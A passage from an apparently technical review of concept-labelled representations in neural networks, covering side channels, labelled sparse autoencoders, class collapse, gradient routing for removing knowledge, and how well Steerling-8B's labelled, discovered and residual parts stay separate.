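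One test of CREAM's side channel used small pictures of clothes with eight labelled categories, which don't distinguish a T-shirt from a shirt. A linear classifier given the true categories was 60% accurate. CREAM reached 57.1% without its side channel and 92.4% with it, almost the same as an ordinary network (92.7%). The side-channel values varied a lot for classes that the categories can't separate, such as T-shirts and shirts, but were nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the categories identify. This is good evidence that the channel mainly supplied information missing from the labels.

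When the researchers added season labels, which made the concepts complete, models with a higher CCI gained more accuracy from corrections. On the bird data, removing up to 55% of the concepts hardly changed accuracy, because the side channel compensated. CCI fell below the threshold once about 40% of the concepts were gone when p was 0.1, but stayed above it with only about 10% of them left when p was 0.8.

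Debot and Marra tried a similar form of dropout on the celebrity photographs. Dropout raised SIS only as far as it could without reducing accuracy, and their own penalty raised SIS further. This fits the calculation above, since dropout lets the output use information that the concepts lack.

### Sparse autoencoders with some labelled latents

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations of a trained, frozen language model using a large set of latents, only some of which are active for any given word. Labels can tie a few of these latents to chosen concepts. The main loss is the error in reconstructing the activations, so it too allows a concept to appear in both the labelled and the unlabelled latents.

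In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained such an autoencoder, with 24,576 latents and no penalty on overlap, on Llama 3 8B. The 26 labelled concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. Each concept's assigned latent predicted it better than any other latent did.

The local score measures how isolated each concept is. It is twice the difference in accuracy between the best single latent and the second-best. The overall score (FMS@1) also accounts for the accuracy of the best latent and how much additional latents improve the prediction. Labels raised FMS@1 from 0.27 to 0.52 on average, and the local score from 0.02 to 0.29.

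The accuracy of the best remaining latent follows from these figures.

| Concept | Best latent, no labels | Labelled latent | Best latent left after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69% | 78% | 71% |
| Shakespearean style | 69% | 89% | 72% |
| Private information | 71% | 91% | about 72% |

After the labelled latent was removed, the best remaining latent predicted the concept at least as well as any single latent in the autoencoder trained without labels. Training with labels therefore produced a better detector for each concept but apparently didn't remove the concept from the other latents.

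Some of the information about toxicity in the other latents isn't duplication. A single latent for toxicity can't reconstruct the difference between an insult and a threat, so other latents have to encode that difference, and they also predict toxicity. Härle and colleagues found that removing five latents isolated toxicity much better than removing one, which they attribute to such sub-concepts. Comparing the other latents' accuracy at predicting toxicity with the accuracy expected from the sub-concepts alone, rather than with the 50% expected from guessing, would show how much is a true copy. Härle and colleagues suggest penalising correlation or mutual information as a next step.

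The copies didn't prevent steering. Härle and colleagues strengthen or weaken a concept by adding its labelled latent's direction to the language model's activations, without replacing the other latents. The labelled autoencoder scored 0.98 for reducing toxicity and 0.72 for Shakespearean style on a measure that combines control of the concept with text quality, compared with 0.95 and 0.64 for the unlabelled one.

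In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) penalised the squared correlations between labelled and free latents. Like whitening, this removes only linear overlap. They first trained the autoencoder without labels and then added the labels, because using the full loss from the start could make the assignment of concepts unstable. They also used another loss to train the labelled latents to predict the correct answer to a question without the free latents.

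The language model was GPT-2, fine-tuned to answer questions about 1,000 invented people. Six labelled latents each represented one kind of fact, such as birth date or university, and another 10,000 latents were unlabelled. Switching from one labelled latent to another changed the answer to the corresponding kind of fact in 94.8% of cases. In a harder task with 20 relations and two steps of reasoning, these swaps succeeded four times as often as with an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

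The success rate reflects all the losses, so by itself it doesn't show how much the correlation penalty contributed. Yang and colleagues also found that stronger swaps preserved the rest of the output less faithfully. A strong swap may therefore succeed by outweighing a copy of the concept in the free latents, while somewhat degrading everything else those latents encode.

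## Does an auxiliary loss preserve features that nobody labelled?

An auxiliary loss can change what a model encodes, including features that nobody labelled. For example, training a wing-colour head on a species classifier also adjusts the shared weights that compute unlabelled features such as pose and lighting. Training may leave these features readable in the shared layer, weaken them, or move them into the part of the network that handles the label. The sparse autoencoders' labels can't change what the language model encodes, because that model has already finished training.

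Much of the evidence comes from networks trained only on labels, which is like setting λ so high that the main loss no longer matters. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical auxiliary loss.

### Training on one feature weakens the others

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that each combined one of ten shapes with one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained each image classifier to predict only one of these properties. The three properties varied independently, so the two unlabelled ones did not help with the task. They then froze each network and trained linear probes on its upper layers to predict all three properties.

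Probe results from a trained network need to be compared with results from an untrained one, because random weights already pass on much of the input. A probe could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a standard image classifier. In a second dataset, where small copies of one letter formed the outline of a larger one, probes on the same untrained layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Above-chance probe accuracy on a trained network therefore does not show that training helped preserve the feature.

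Training made the labelled property easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. It made the unlabelled properties harder to read, though the probes still did better than chance. In AlexNet, the unlabelled properties also became harder to read from one layer to the next, so a probe on the last hidden layer could miss a feature that an earlier layer still contained.

### Finer classes under one label

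Training on a label can also remove distinctions among the examples that share it. Crows and blackbirds both have the label "black wings", so a network trained only to predict wing colour doesn't need features that distinguish them.

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described an extreme form of this, called neural collapse, in the last hidden layer of classifiers trained well past the point of zero training error. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) defines it for classes with equal numbers of examples. Every example's vector zᵢ becomes equal to the mean of its class:

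zᵢ = μ_c for every example i in class c

The class means also become equally far from their common centre and from each other, and the output layer's weights for each class point in the direction from that centre to the class's mean. With five classes, the cosine between any two means, measured from the centre, is −0.25. If wing colour were the only label, all black-winged birds would have the same vector, and no probe could separate crows from blackbirds.

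Ordinary training doesn't enforce this limit, according to *Neural Collapse by Design*, but supervised contrastive learning can push a network towards it. This method pulls together the vectors of images with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. If this makes the vectors of different subclasses merge, researchers call it class collapse.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-100, using only the labels for its 20 groups of classes. A linear classifier on the representation then identified the exact class, out of 100, for 26.11% of test images. Knowing only the group would allow at most 20%, so the collapse was severe but not complete. Adding an unsupervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of two altered copies of the same image, raised this accuracy to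 41.37%.

A network can minimise the supervised loss without this collapse occurring on new images. Xue and colleagues prove, for a linear network, that some solutions with the lowest loss merge the subclasses in the training data but still separate them in test data. The solution with the smallest weights merges them in both, because responding to the subclass requires larger weights and doesn't lower the loss. They conjecture that gradient descent leads to collapse because it favours simple solutions like this one.

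In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) report a much more encouraging result. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained an ordinary classifier on the five labels. By the standard measures, the representation collapsed into five clusters, but within each cluster the two original classes still formed separate groups, very close together.

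To measure how much of the distinction between the original classes remained, the experimenters used an algorithm to split each cluster in two without labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. The classifier was more than 93% accurate on the original ten classes, about as accurate as a network trained with all ten labels. The experimenters had to know that each cluster contained two classes, and they used the true labels to match groups with classes, but neither would help much if the representation had lost the distinction. The classes also remained separate after 1,000 passes through the data.

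A representation can therefore be collapsed by the usual measures and still contain almost complete information about the subclasses. The measures compare the spread within a class with the distance between classes, whereas a probe can magnify a small difference as long as it is consistent. The same effect explains the bottleneck scores of 0.93 for crows and 0.92 for blackbirds.

The two studies differ in their losses, but the choice of classes probably matters too. An aeroplane looks nothing like a dog, whereas the official groups of CIFAR-100 contain similar things. When Yang and colleagues trained on those official groups, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from buses and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. When they assigned the same 100 classes to 20 groups at random, the classes within each group separated much better. The number of classes and labels was the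 same in both cases, so this is good evidence that similarity determines which distinctions survive. The evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, though, and a probe might still separate classes that look mixed in them.

In the bird example, a person reading the shared layer is therefore more likely to find a gross difference, such as whether the bird is flying or on a branch, than the difference between two similar beaks. The result also depends on the network's design. Yang and colleagues found the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet image classifiers, but not in VGG.

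### How a labelled region absorbs unlabelled examples

Unlabelled information can also move into the part of the network reserved for a label. The best evidence comes from gradient routing, which leaves the loss unchanged and controls which weights an example can update. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set aside a region of the network for a chosen concept. Every example passes through the whole network, but when an example has the concept's label, a mask blocks its gradients outside the region, so only the region's weights update. Unlabelled examples update all the weights. The designer can later delete the region to remove the concept.

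Confining a concept to one region of a network would be of little use if the unlabelled examples taught it to the rest. Cloud and colleagues propose that a process they call absorption limits this spread. Labelled examples first create useful features in the region. Those features are also active on related unlabelled examples, where they reduce the error. Gradients depend on the remaining error, so the training signal for other weights to learn the same thing is then weaker.

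Suppose a weight w_f inside the region and a weight w_r outside it multiply the same feature, both start at zero, and their sum should be 1. If 80% of the examples have labels, w_f is updated on every example and w_r only on the unlabelled 20%, so w_f grows five times as fast. Training stops when w_f is 0.83 and w_r is 0.17. Deleting the region then removes 83% of the feature's effect. If the designer had instead discarded the labelled examples and trained on the rest, w_r would eventually have reached 1.

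#### Evidence from small language models

Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter language model on children's stories and tried to make it forget stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing reduced the model's ability to predict such stories more than discarding the labelled ones did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

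A competing design, DEMix, gave labelled and unlabelled stories separate modules, with only one active at a time. When labels were incomplete, deleting the module for forest stories didn't reduce the model's ability with those stories at all. This fits the explanation, because a module switched off for unlabelled stories can't reduce the error on them and so can't absorb anything from them.

They also tested whether labelling a few words would affect a broader subject. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a small region. After deleting that region, they trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage, then on two virology texts to see whether the knowledge would quickly return. The table shows how much the prediction loss rose compared with the original model.

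| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed words | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| Ordinary text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

The lasting damage to virology was more than five times the damage to ordinary text, and it hardly changed when the test excluded the 20 words, so the region must have held more than those words. But deletion alone did more harm to ordinary text than to virology, which means the region also held much that the rest of the model relied on.

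In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the single word "California" to one dimension of a language model. The words most closely aligned with that dimension afterwards included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. They take this as a sign that routing localises a broader concept. The same result might also appear if routing only moved "California" to a known place and its usual neighbours moved with it, as related colours did around the red anchor. Comparing these words with the neighbours of "California" in an ordinary model would help to decide between the two explanations.

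#### Measuring how much escapes

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method and measured how much the rest of the network still learns from unlabelled examples. The original method blocked gradients at the activations, which still allowed labelled examples to update some weights outside the region. The new version, selective gradient masking, blocks updates to the weights themselves. It also switches the region off for some examples known to lack the concept, so that the rest of the model learns to work without that region.

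Researchers trained models on English and Spanish stories, with some of the Spanish unlabelled, then tried to remove the Spanish by deleting the region of the model meant to hold it. They measured leakage as the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to predict Spanish as well as the model did after deletion, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007. Discarding the labelled Spanish and training an ordinary model on the rest would have given a leakage of 1.

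Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. These figures may somewhat understate leakage, since a model can score badly on Spanish just because deletion makes Spanish words very improbable overall. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other comparisons but not in this one.

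They also looked for absorption more directly, by measuring how strongly individual texts would update each part of a trained model with no masks applied. Spanish texts mainly updated the reserved region, and English texts mainly updated the rest. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the model had been trained with perfect labels, so the test shows what happens once the concept is already in the reserved region, not how it gets there when labels are missing. The weights outside the region also received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

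A test on Wikipedia was more realistic because an automatic classifier labelled whole articles. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, but plenty of biology appears in articles about medicine or chemistry. In a model with 254 million parameters, selective gradient masking removed more knowledge of biology than filtering out the biology articles did. It also removed more than a stricter filter that dropped medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well, and it kept some of the knowledge of those subjects that the stricter filter lost. Masking needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same performance on other subjects.

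The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. When Shilov and colleagues retrained the model on a mixture that included biology, it needed 350 steps to match a model that had never had biology removed. A model that had learned biology normally and then been altered to suppress it needed only 50 steps. The model trained with the strict filter also needed 350, which suggests that little biology had remained in the rest of the network.

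These models are small, but *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied gradient routing to models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. An ordinary auxiliary loss doesn't block any gradients, so it gives the labelled direction no such head start. The rest of the layer can learn the same feature from the labelled examples, so absorption should be weaker.

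### What decides whether a feature survives

#### Whether another loss needs it

A label loss does not constrain any feature that its head ignores. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows this with a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Adding another facial attribute to the representation, while forcing the output to ignore it, made the attribute readable to a probe and left the smile predictions unchanged. This is true by construction, but it means that a designer can't infer what else the layer contains from accuracy on the labelled task.

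The main loss preserves features that help reduce it. In species classification, for example, it preserves beak shape but not lighting. A loss for reconstructing the input preserves much more. Cloud and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained only on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 could also reconstruct 5 to 9 with low error, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes.

The need can also be indirect, and then a label on one feature may rescue another. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, studied joint-embedding predictive architectures, in which an encoder learns to predict its own next representation, as in the object-counting experiment of Yu and colleagues. Levy and colleagues prove that, under ideal training, the encoder keeps the set of features S, among those that fit its capacity, with the largest value of

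I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S))

where Yₜ(S) stands for the values of those features at time t. What counts is how well the whole set predicts its own future, so one can't rank the features separately.

They illustrate this with a traffic light that changes at random and a cyclist who obeys it. The following numbers are invented to show the effect of a label. Suppose that each feature has two equally likely values and the representation has room for two features. The cyclist's next move depends only on the current light. The weather and a parked car change slowly, and the current state of each provides 0.6 bits of information about its next state.

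| Features kept | Information about their own next values |
|---|---|
| Weather and parked car | 1.2 bits |
| Traffic light and cyclist | 1.0 bit |
| Cyclist and weather | 0.6 bits |

Without labels, the encoder keeps the weather and the parked car. If an auxiliary loss forces it to keep the cyclist, the best feature to keep with it is the traffic light, at 1.0 bit instead of 0.6. Labelling the cyclist therefore makes the encoder keep the light, which nobody labelled, and drop both the weather and the parked car.

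Levy and colleagues observed this pattern in trained networks. They used simple image sequences, controlling which images predicted which, and encoders too small to represent everything in them. An auxiliary loss for reconstructing one image strengthened the representation of the image predictively linked to it, which the loss did not target, and weakened competing features. This is the most direct evidence here that an ordinary auxiliary loss strengthens some unlabelled features and weakens others, although the scenes were artificial and the encoders were deliberately made too small.

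#### Whether there is room for it

When features have to share dimensions, an unneeded one can do active harm. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied an autoencoder that squeezes 16 features into four dimensions. Each feature i adds its value xᵢ times a vector eᵢ to the hidden layer. If the output for feature A reads the layer with weights u_A, it receives

(u_A · e_A) x_A + (u_A · e_B) x_B + …

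The second term is interference from feature B. Sixteen vectors can't all be at right angles in four dimensions, so some interference is unavoidable, and training can reduce the error for A by shrinking e_B. Samanta and colleagues confirmed that training only the other 15 outputs could weaken B, though flexible probes still found traces of B.

With enough dimensions, e_B could lie at right angles to every direction the outputs read, and this pressure would disappear. Xue and colleagues found a related benefit of extra space in unsupervised contrastive learning. They added an irrelevant random bit to each CIFAR-100 image, which the network could use instead of the image's content to tell images apart. Widening the network from 4 to 128 units raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 11.67% to 38.51%. A wider network is also more capable in general, so the larger representation may not explain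 the whole gain.

#### How easy it is to compute

Hermann and Lampinen tested this with a small network that received strings of 32 bits. Half of the bits contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a hard feature that required comparing bits with one another. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature matched only 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one.

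Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it carried no information about the label. They could read the hard feature only when the network was using it, and non-linear probes did little better. Probes could read individual input bits with about 80% accuracy, so information about the input was still present, but the network hadn't combined it into the hard feature. An easy unlabelled feature may therefore survive without an auxiliary loss, but a hard one may never form unless some loss rewards it.

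Giving the hard feature its own label is an obvious remedy, but a similarity measure may not show whether it worked. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both features, and its representation scored as very similar to that of a network trained on the easy one alone. The measure mostly reflected the easy feature and nearly missed the hard one. Probing for each feature separately avoids this problem.

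#### How closely it follows the label

In the images of coloured shapes, correlating with the label was mostly not enough to preserve a feature. When colour and shape always went together, either could have predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks encoded colour much better. When shape and texture went together, the networks encoded shape better. The other feature was sometimes harder to read than in an untrained network. In each case, the better-encoded feature was the one that had been easier to read before training.

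Hermann and Lampinen then let one feature determine the label and varied how often a second feature matched it. Training weakened the second feature by about the same amount at most levels of correlation. It became slightly easier to read only when it matched 90% of the time. An imperfect predictor adds nothing once the network has a perfect one. But if real wing-colour detectors make mistakes, a correlated beak feature could help correct them, so these results may understate how much correlation protects a feature in practice.

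#### The weight, the layer and the length of training

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out how much weight the labels can have before subclasses merge. Their loss is

L = (1 − α) · L_supervised + α · L_self-supervised

so a small α means that the labels dominate. With m classes and very many examples in each, the best solution avoids complete collapse only if

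α > m / (m − 1 + exp(m / ((m − 1)τ)))

The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. For ten classes, α must exceed 0.549 when τ is 0.5, and 0.804 when τ is 0.9. At the commonly used temperature of 0.1, the full formula gives a threshold of about 0.5% with 200 examples per class, so a designer who looked only at the label weight could badly misjudge the risk.

A network can avoid complete collapse and still lose features that nobody labelled. Lee and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 100 classes at a temperature of 0.1 and measured the variance within each class, on a scale where the variances within and between classes add up to at most 1. They also tested how well a linear classifier could perform 11 other tasks using the networks' representations, including identifying the bird species.

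| Self-supervised weight α | Variance within classes | Average accuracy on 11 tasks | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labels only) | 0.014 | 68.00% | 36.05% |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.16% | 35.45% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06% | 38.48% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36% | 36.46% |
| 1 (no labels) | 0.830 | 63.06% | 30.40% |

A balanced loss did best, but it beat labels alone by only about one point on average. Using no labels was clearly worse, even though it left the most variation within classes. Training on labels for one set of classes evidently produced features that were useful for others, similar to the eavesdropping Caruana described.

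The network trained only on labels had almost no variance within classes but still did nearly as well as the best network, probably because variance and performance were measured at different layers. Lee and colleagues measured variance at the output of a small extra network, where the contrastive loss acts, then removed that network and tested the layers below it. Those layers can keep distinctions that the extra network's output has merged. A search for unlabelled features should therefore cover earlier layers as well as the one that feeds the auxiliary head.

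Longer training tends to weaken distinctions that the labels leave out. Yang and colleagues trained networks on ten classes merged in pairs into five labels. The ten original classes formed clusters early in training, and the clusters that shared a label moved closer together later. Xue and colleagues saw accuracy on the 100 classes rise for about 200 passes through the data and then fall, while accuracy on the 20 labelled groups never dropped. A team that decided when to stop using only performance on the labelled task would keep training after the unlabelled distinctions had begun to weaken.

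## Does the separation hold in a large language model?

Researchers added concept labels to the largest language models discussed so far only after the models' main training. The company Guide Labs used concept labels from the start of training for Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it learns to fill in masked tokens and generates text by filling in blocks of 64 tokens.

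The training corpus is too large to label by hand, so the labels come from an automatic system. A language model tagged passages from 6.6 million documents, the researchers grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, and a smaller network then labelled the whole corpus. This network worked on chunks of typically around 150 tokens, so a label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which word.

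### Three parts of one vector

For each token, the main network produces a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes h straight to an output layer, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Steerling-8B first rewrites it as a sum:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The labelled part is k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, where kᵢ measures how strongly the network detects concept i, from 0 to 1, and Kᵢ is a learned vector for that concept. The discovered part û has the same form but uses 101,196 unlabelled concepts. The residual ε = h − k̂ − û is what these two parts leave out, so the remainder is û + ε.

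In a bottleneck with a side channel, the labelled and free activations occupy separate dimensions, and the output layer can weight them differently. Here all three parts lie in the same 4,096 dimensions, and the output layer receives only their sum. Because that layer is linear, the score of a word y still splits exactly into three terms,

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y holds the output weights for that word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "deposit" scores 6 in a passage about renting. The labelled concept "tenancy law" supplies 2 points, the discovered concepts 3 and the residual 1. Setting the labelled concept to zero and leaving the rest alone lowers the score by 2. If the other 4 points partly come from a second encoding of tenancy law, the model may well go on writing about deposits.

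### What each loss trains

The main loss measures how well the model predicts masked tokens from h̄. Training adds three more losses with equal weight.

The concept loss first combines the detections at the masked tokens of a chunk,

k_c(chunk) = 1 − Π (1 − k_c,t)

which is the probability that concept c occurs at least once if the detections are independent. It then compares this probability with the chunk's label. One confident detection anywhere in the chunk is enough.

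The reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to supply whatever the true labels leave unexplained. If k̂* is the sum of the vectors of the concepts that are actually labelled, the loss is the average of

‖û − (h − k̂*)‖²

The independence loss penalises overlap between the two parts:

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

Here Φ and Ψ hold k̂ and û for M masked tokens, with their means subtracted, and d is 4,096. Apart from the scaling, this is the covariance penalty from the bird experiments, with every pair of dimensions included.

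The reconstruction and independence losses update only the head that produces the discovered concepts. They don't train the main network to produce a hidden state that is easier to separate, so they can only change how what remains after the labelled part is divided between û and ε. If the penalty removes a copy of "tenancy law" from û, that copy can end up in ε, which the original independence loss did not cover.

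The model's own detections are unreliable early on, so training starts by replacing k̂ with k̂*, which uses the true labels, and û with the ideal remainder, h − k̂*. These replacements add up to h, so the output layer at first receives what it would in an ordinary model. The probability of using k̂* falls to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining, and the probability of using h − k̂* falls to 0.5 by the end. Mid-training, a shorter stage on the last 150 billion tokens, removes both replacements.

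Trial runs of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters show why the labels stay for so long. When Madsen and colleagues reduced the probability of inserting true labels to zero during pretraining, the model predicted text just as well, but the labelled vectors' top words became less relevant. A language model rated the match between each concept's name and its vector's top words at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5. Inserting true labels seems to tie a vector to its concept, much as the intervention loss did for the neurons of the bird classifier. Withdrawing the ideal remainder early had only modest effects.

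### Do larger models separate the parts better?

To study the effect of scale, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller versions as both diffusion models and ordinary next-word predictors, with main networks of 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They tracked the concept loss, the independence loss, alignment (the rating of the labelled vectors' top words), and concept contribution (the share of a word's score that comes from k̂ and û together). All four measures improved with more compute in both kinds of model.

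They fitted each measure m in two ways. The first uses only total compute C, and the second uses the number of parameters P and training tokens D separately:

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β)

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P·P^(−α) + A_D·D^(−β))

The first explained 49% to 75% of the variation between models, and the second explained 62% to 94%. The table compares their predictions with the values for Steerling-8B after mid-training.

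| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that Steerling-8B's independence loss was better than the first formula predicted. But the second formula fits the small diffusion models much better on this measure (R² of 0.94 against 0.75), and Steerling-8B separates its parts considerably worse than that formula predicts. Neither prediction is secure, because Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest small runs and had a different training recipe. The small models are good evidence that separation, as measured here, improves with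 scale over their own range, but they don't show whether the improvement continues to 8 billion parameters.

The agreement on concept loss is less impressive than it looks, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk, so a detector can have a low loss without using the text. If every chunk had ten labels and all concepts were equally common, always predicting the average frequency would give a loss of 0.0027. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model's release, reports better evidence that the detectors work, an AUC of 96.2% on held-out text.

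### What the independence loss can miss

The independence loss detects only linear overlap. The example of the four bird species showed that two parts can have zero covariance even when one holds a complete copy of the other's information, and that a linear output layer can use that copy. Madsen and colleagues argue that a linear test is the right one because the three parts are summed and the output layer is linear. Their argument works for dividing a score among the parts, but it doesn't rule out such a copy.

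The loss also depends on the size of the vectors. Halving û at every token cuts the loss to a quarter without changing any correlation. This matters for the scaling results because Madsen and colleagues evaluated the small models after a final phase that withdrew the true labels and kept only the 32 strongest labelled and 128 strongest discovered concepts at each token. Before that phase, compute explained only 14% of the variation between models. During it, the independence loss fell by a factor of 3 to 10. Dropping most of the discovered concepts could have made û smaller, so some of the fall may not reflect better separation.

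The formula also doesn't give zero for two unrelated parts, because chance covariances remain in a finite sample. The expected value for unrelated parts is about the average variance of a dimension in k̂ times the average variance of a dimension in û. Without those variances, one can't tell whether 1.55 is close to independence or far from it. Pairing each token's k̂ with the û of a random other token and recomputing the loss would provide a baseline.

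Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, applied a second test to an earlier design. At every model size, probes detected a concept better in the concept representation than in the rest. This makes the labelled part the better place to look for a concept, but the rest may still hold a copy, as it did in the sparse autoencoder of Härle and colleagues.

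### Overlap late in training

The independence loss stayed near zero for about the first two thirds of Steerling-8B's pretraining. It then rose sharply, peaked at around 2.7, and ended at 1.91.

Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two gradual changes in training. The typical share of masked tokens had increased from 20% towards 80%, which left the model little context for detecting concepts, and the output layer relied more on the model's own detections. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mainly that the changes roughly coincided with the rise. The match is imperfect, because the probability of inserting true labels had reached its minimum halfway through training, well before the rise. The trial runs had shown no such effect.

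The independence loss may also have risen partly because k̂ and û grew larger. Concept contribution climbed from 0.62 to 0.85 during pretraining, including the period when the loss increased. Growth in k̂ and û would raise the loss even if the correlations between them stayed constant. Dividing each covariance by the product of the two standard deviations would show how much of the increase came from stronger correlations.

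For mid-training, the researchers returned to masking rates spread evenly between 5% and 95%. They split the independence loss into two terms, one for overlap between k̂ and û and one for overlap between k̂ and the residual ε, so that a copy in the residual would also be penalized. They also raised the dropout rate on the residual from 10% to 30%. The independence loss, still measured between k̂ and û, fell by 19% to 1.55.

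Training the model to follow instructions then raised it to 2.86, higher than the peak in pretraining, despite the same penalties. A measurement on the base model is therefore a poor guide to the separation in the version that answers users' questions. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in a dialogue, where a question and its answer can differ more than neighbouring passages of ordinary text.

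### How much the labelled concepts contribute

Concept contribution is defined for each predicted word as

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

and then averaged. In its release announcement, Guide Labs gave a figure of over 84% as evidence that the model does not just use the residual. But the numerator includes the discovered concepts. The result would be 87.6% if labelled concepts supplied all of it, and also if they supplied none. The combined figure therefore puts no lower limit on the influence of the concepts that people can name in advance. Reporting the two terms of the numerator separately would fix this.

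Because concept contribution uses absolute values, it can also understate the residual's influence. If the labelled part adds 10 to a word's score, the discovered part subtracts 9 and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 19/20, or 95%, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2. A part that adds 10 to every word's score also has a large contribution, but it doesn't affect which word the model outputs.

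On its software page, Guide Labs calls the residual a small correction term. The design that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 had no residual and passed only k̂ + û to the output layer. In the later trial runs, models trained without a residual had higher error in predicting text throughout. Their accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for models with the residual. Their concept contribution was 100% because the output layer received only k̂ + û.

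Removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because a model can need the residual while it learns and depend on it less afterwards, especially after training with dropout. Multiple-choice benchmarks may also miss damage to the finer details of generated text.

The model needs a residual partly because the discovered part, û, can cover only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. To save memory, the researchers built all 101,196 discovered vectors from the same 256 directions. In the trial runs, this restriction lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80 and had almost no effect on performance.

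### What the discovered concepts stand for

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names a discovered concept by multiplying the concept's vector by the output weights and looking at the highest-scoring words. Some of the resulting groups are easy to recognise, including British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, and typing errors. This is good evidence that training without labels produced some readable directions. However, the top words show what a vector makes the model more likely to write, not which texts activate it.

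Guide Labs also scored the vectors for coherence by combining three measures computed from the model's representations. Labelled concepts mostly scored 0.35 to 0.45 and discovered ones 0.20 to 0.30, though the two groups overlapped considerably. A language model given the concepts' top words and names rated both groups about equally crisp, at 7 to 8 out of 10.

None of the losses requires a discovered concept to have a single meaning. The reconstruction and independence losses depend only on the sum û. With over 100,000 concepts in 256 dimensions, many different sets of activations give the same sum. Limiting the model to 128 active concepts per token reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it.

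It is also unclear whether discovered concepts gather around related labelled ones, as Fraser and Wielopolski would expect around an anchor. A two-dimensional map of all the vectors places the two groups in "distinct but adjacent regions". The design alone could produce this layout, since the discovered vectors share 256 directions while the labelled ones can point anywhere. The map also shows only how the groups lie as a whole, not whether a discovered concept such as "British spelling" is closer to labelled concepts about Britain than to others. A more direct test would be to leave a concept such as tenancy law out of the labels, retrain the model, and check whether the concept appears among the discovered ones and which labelled vectors are near it.

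### Can training make an explanation look right?

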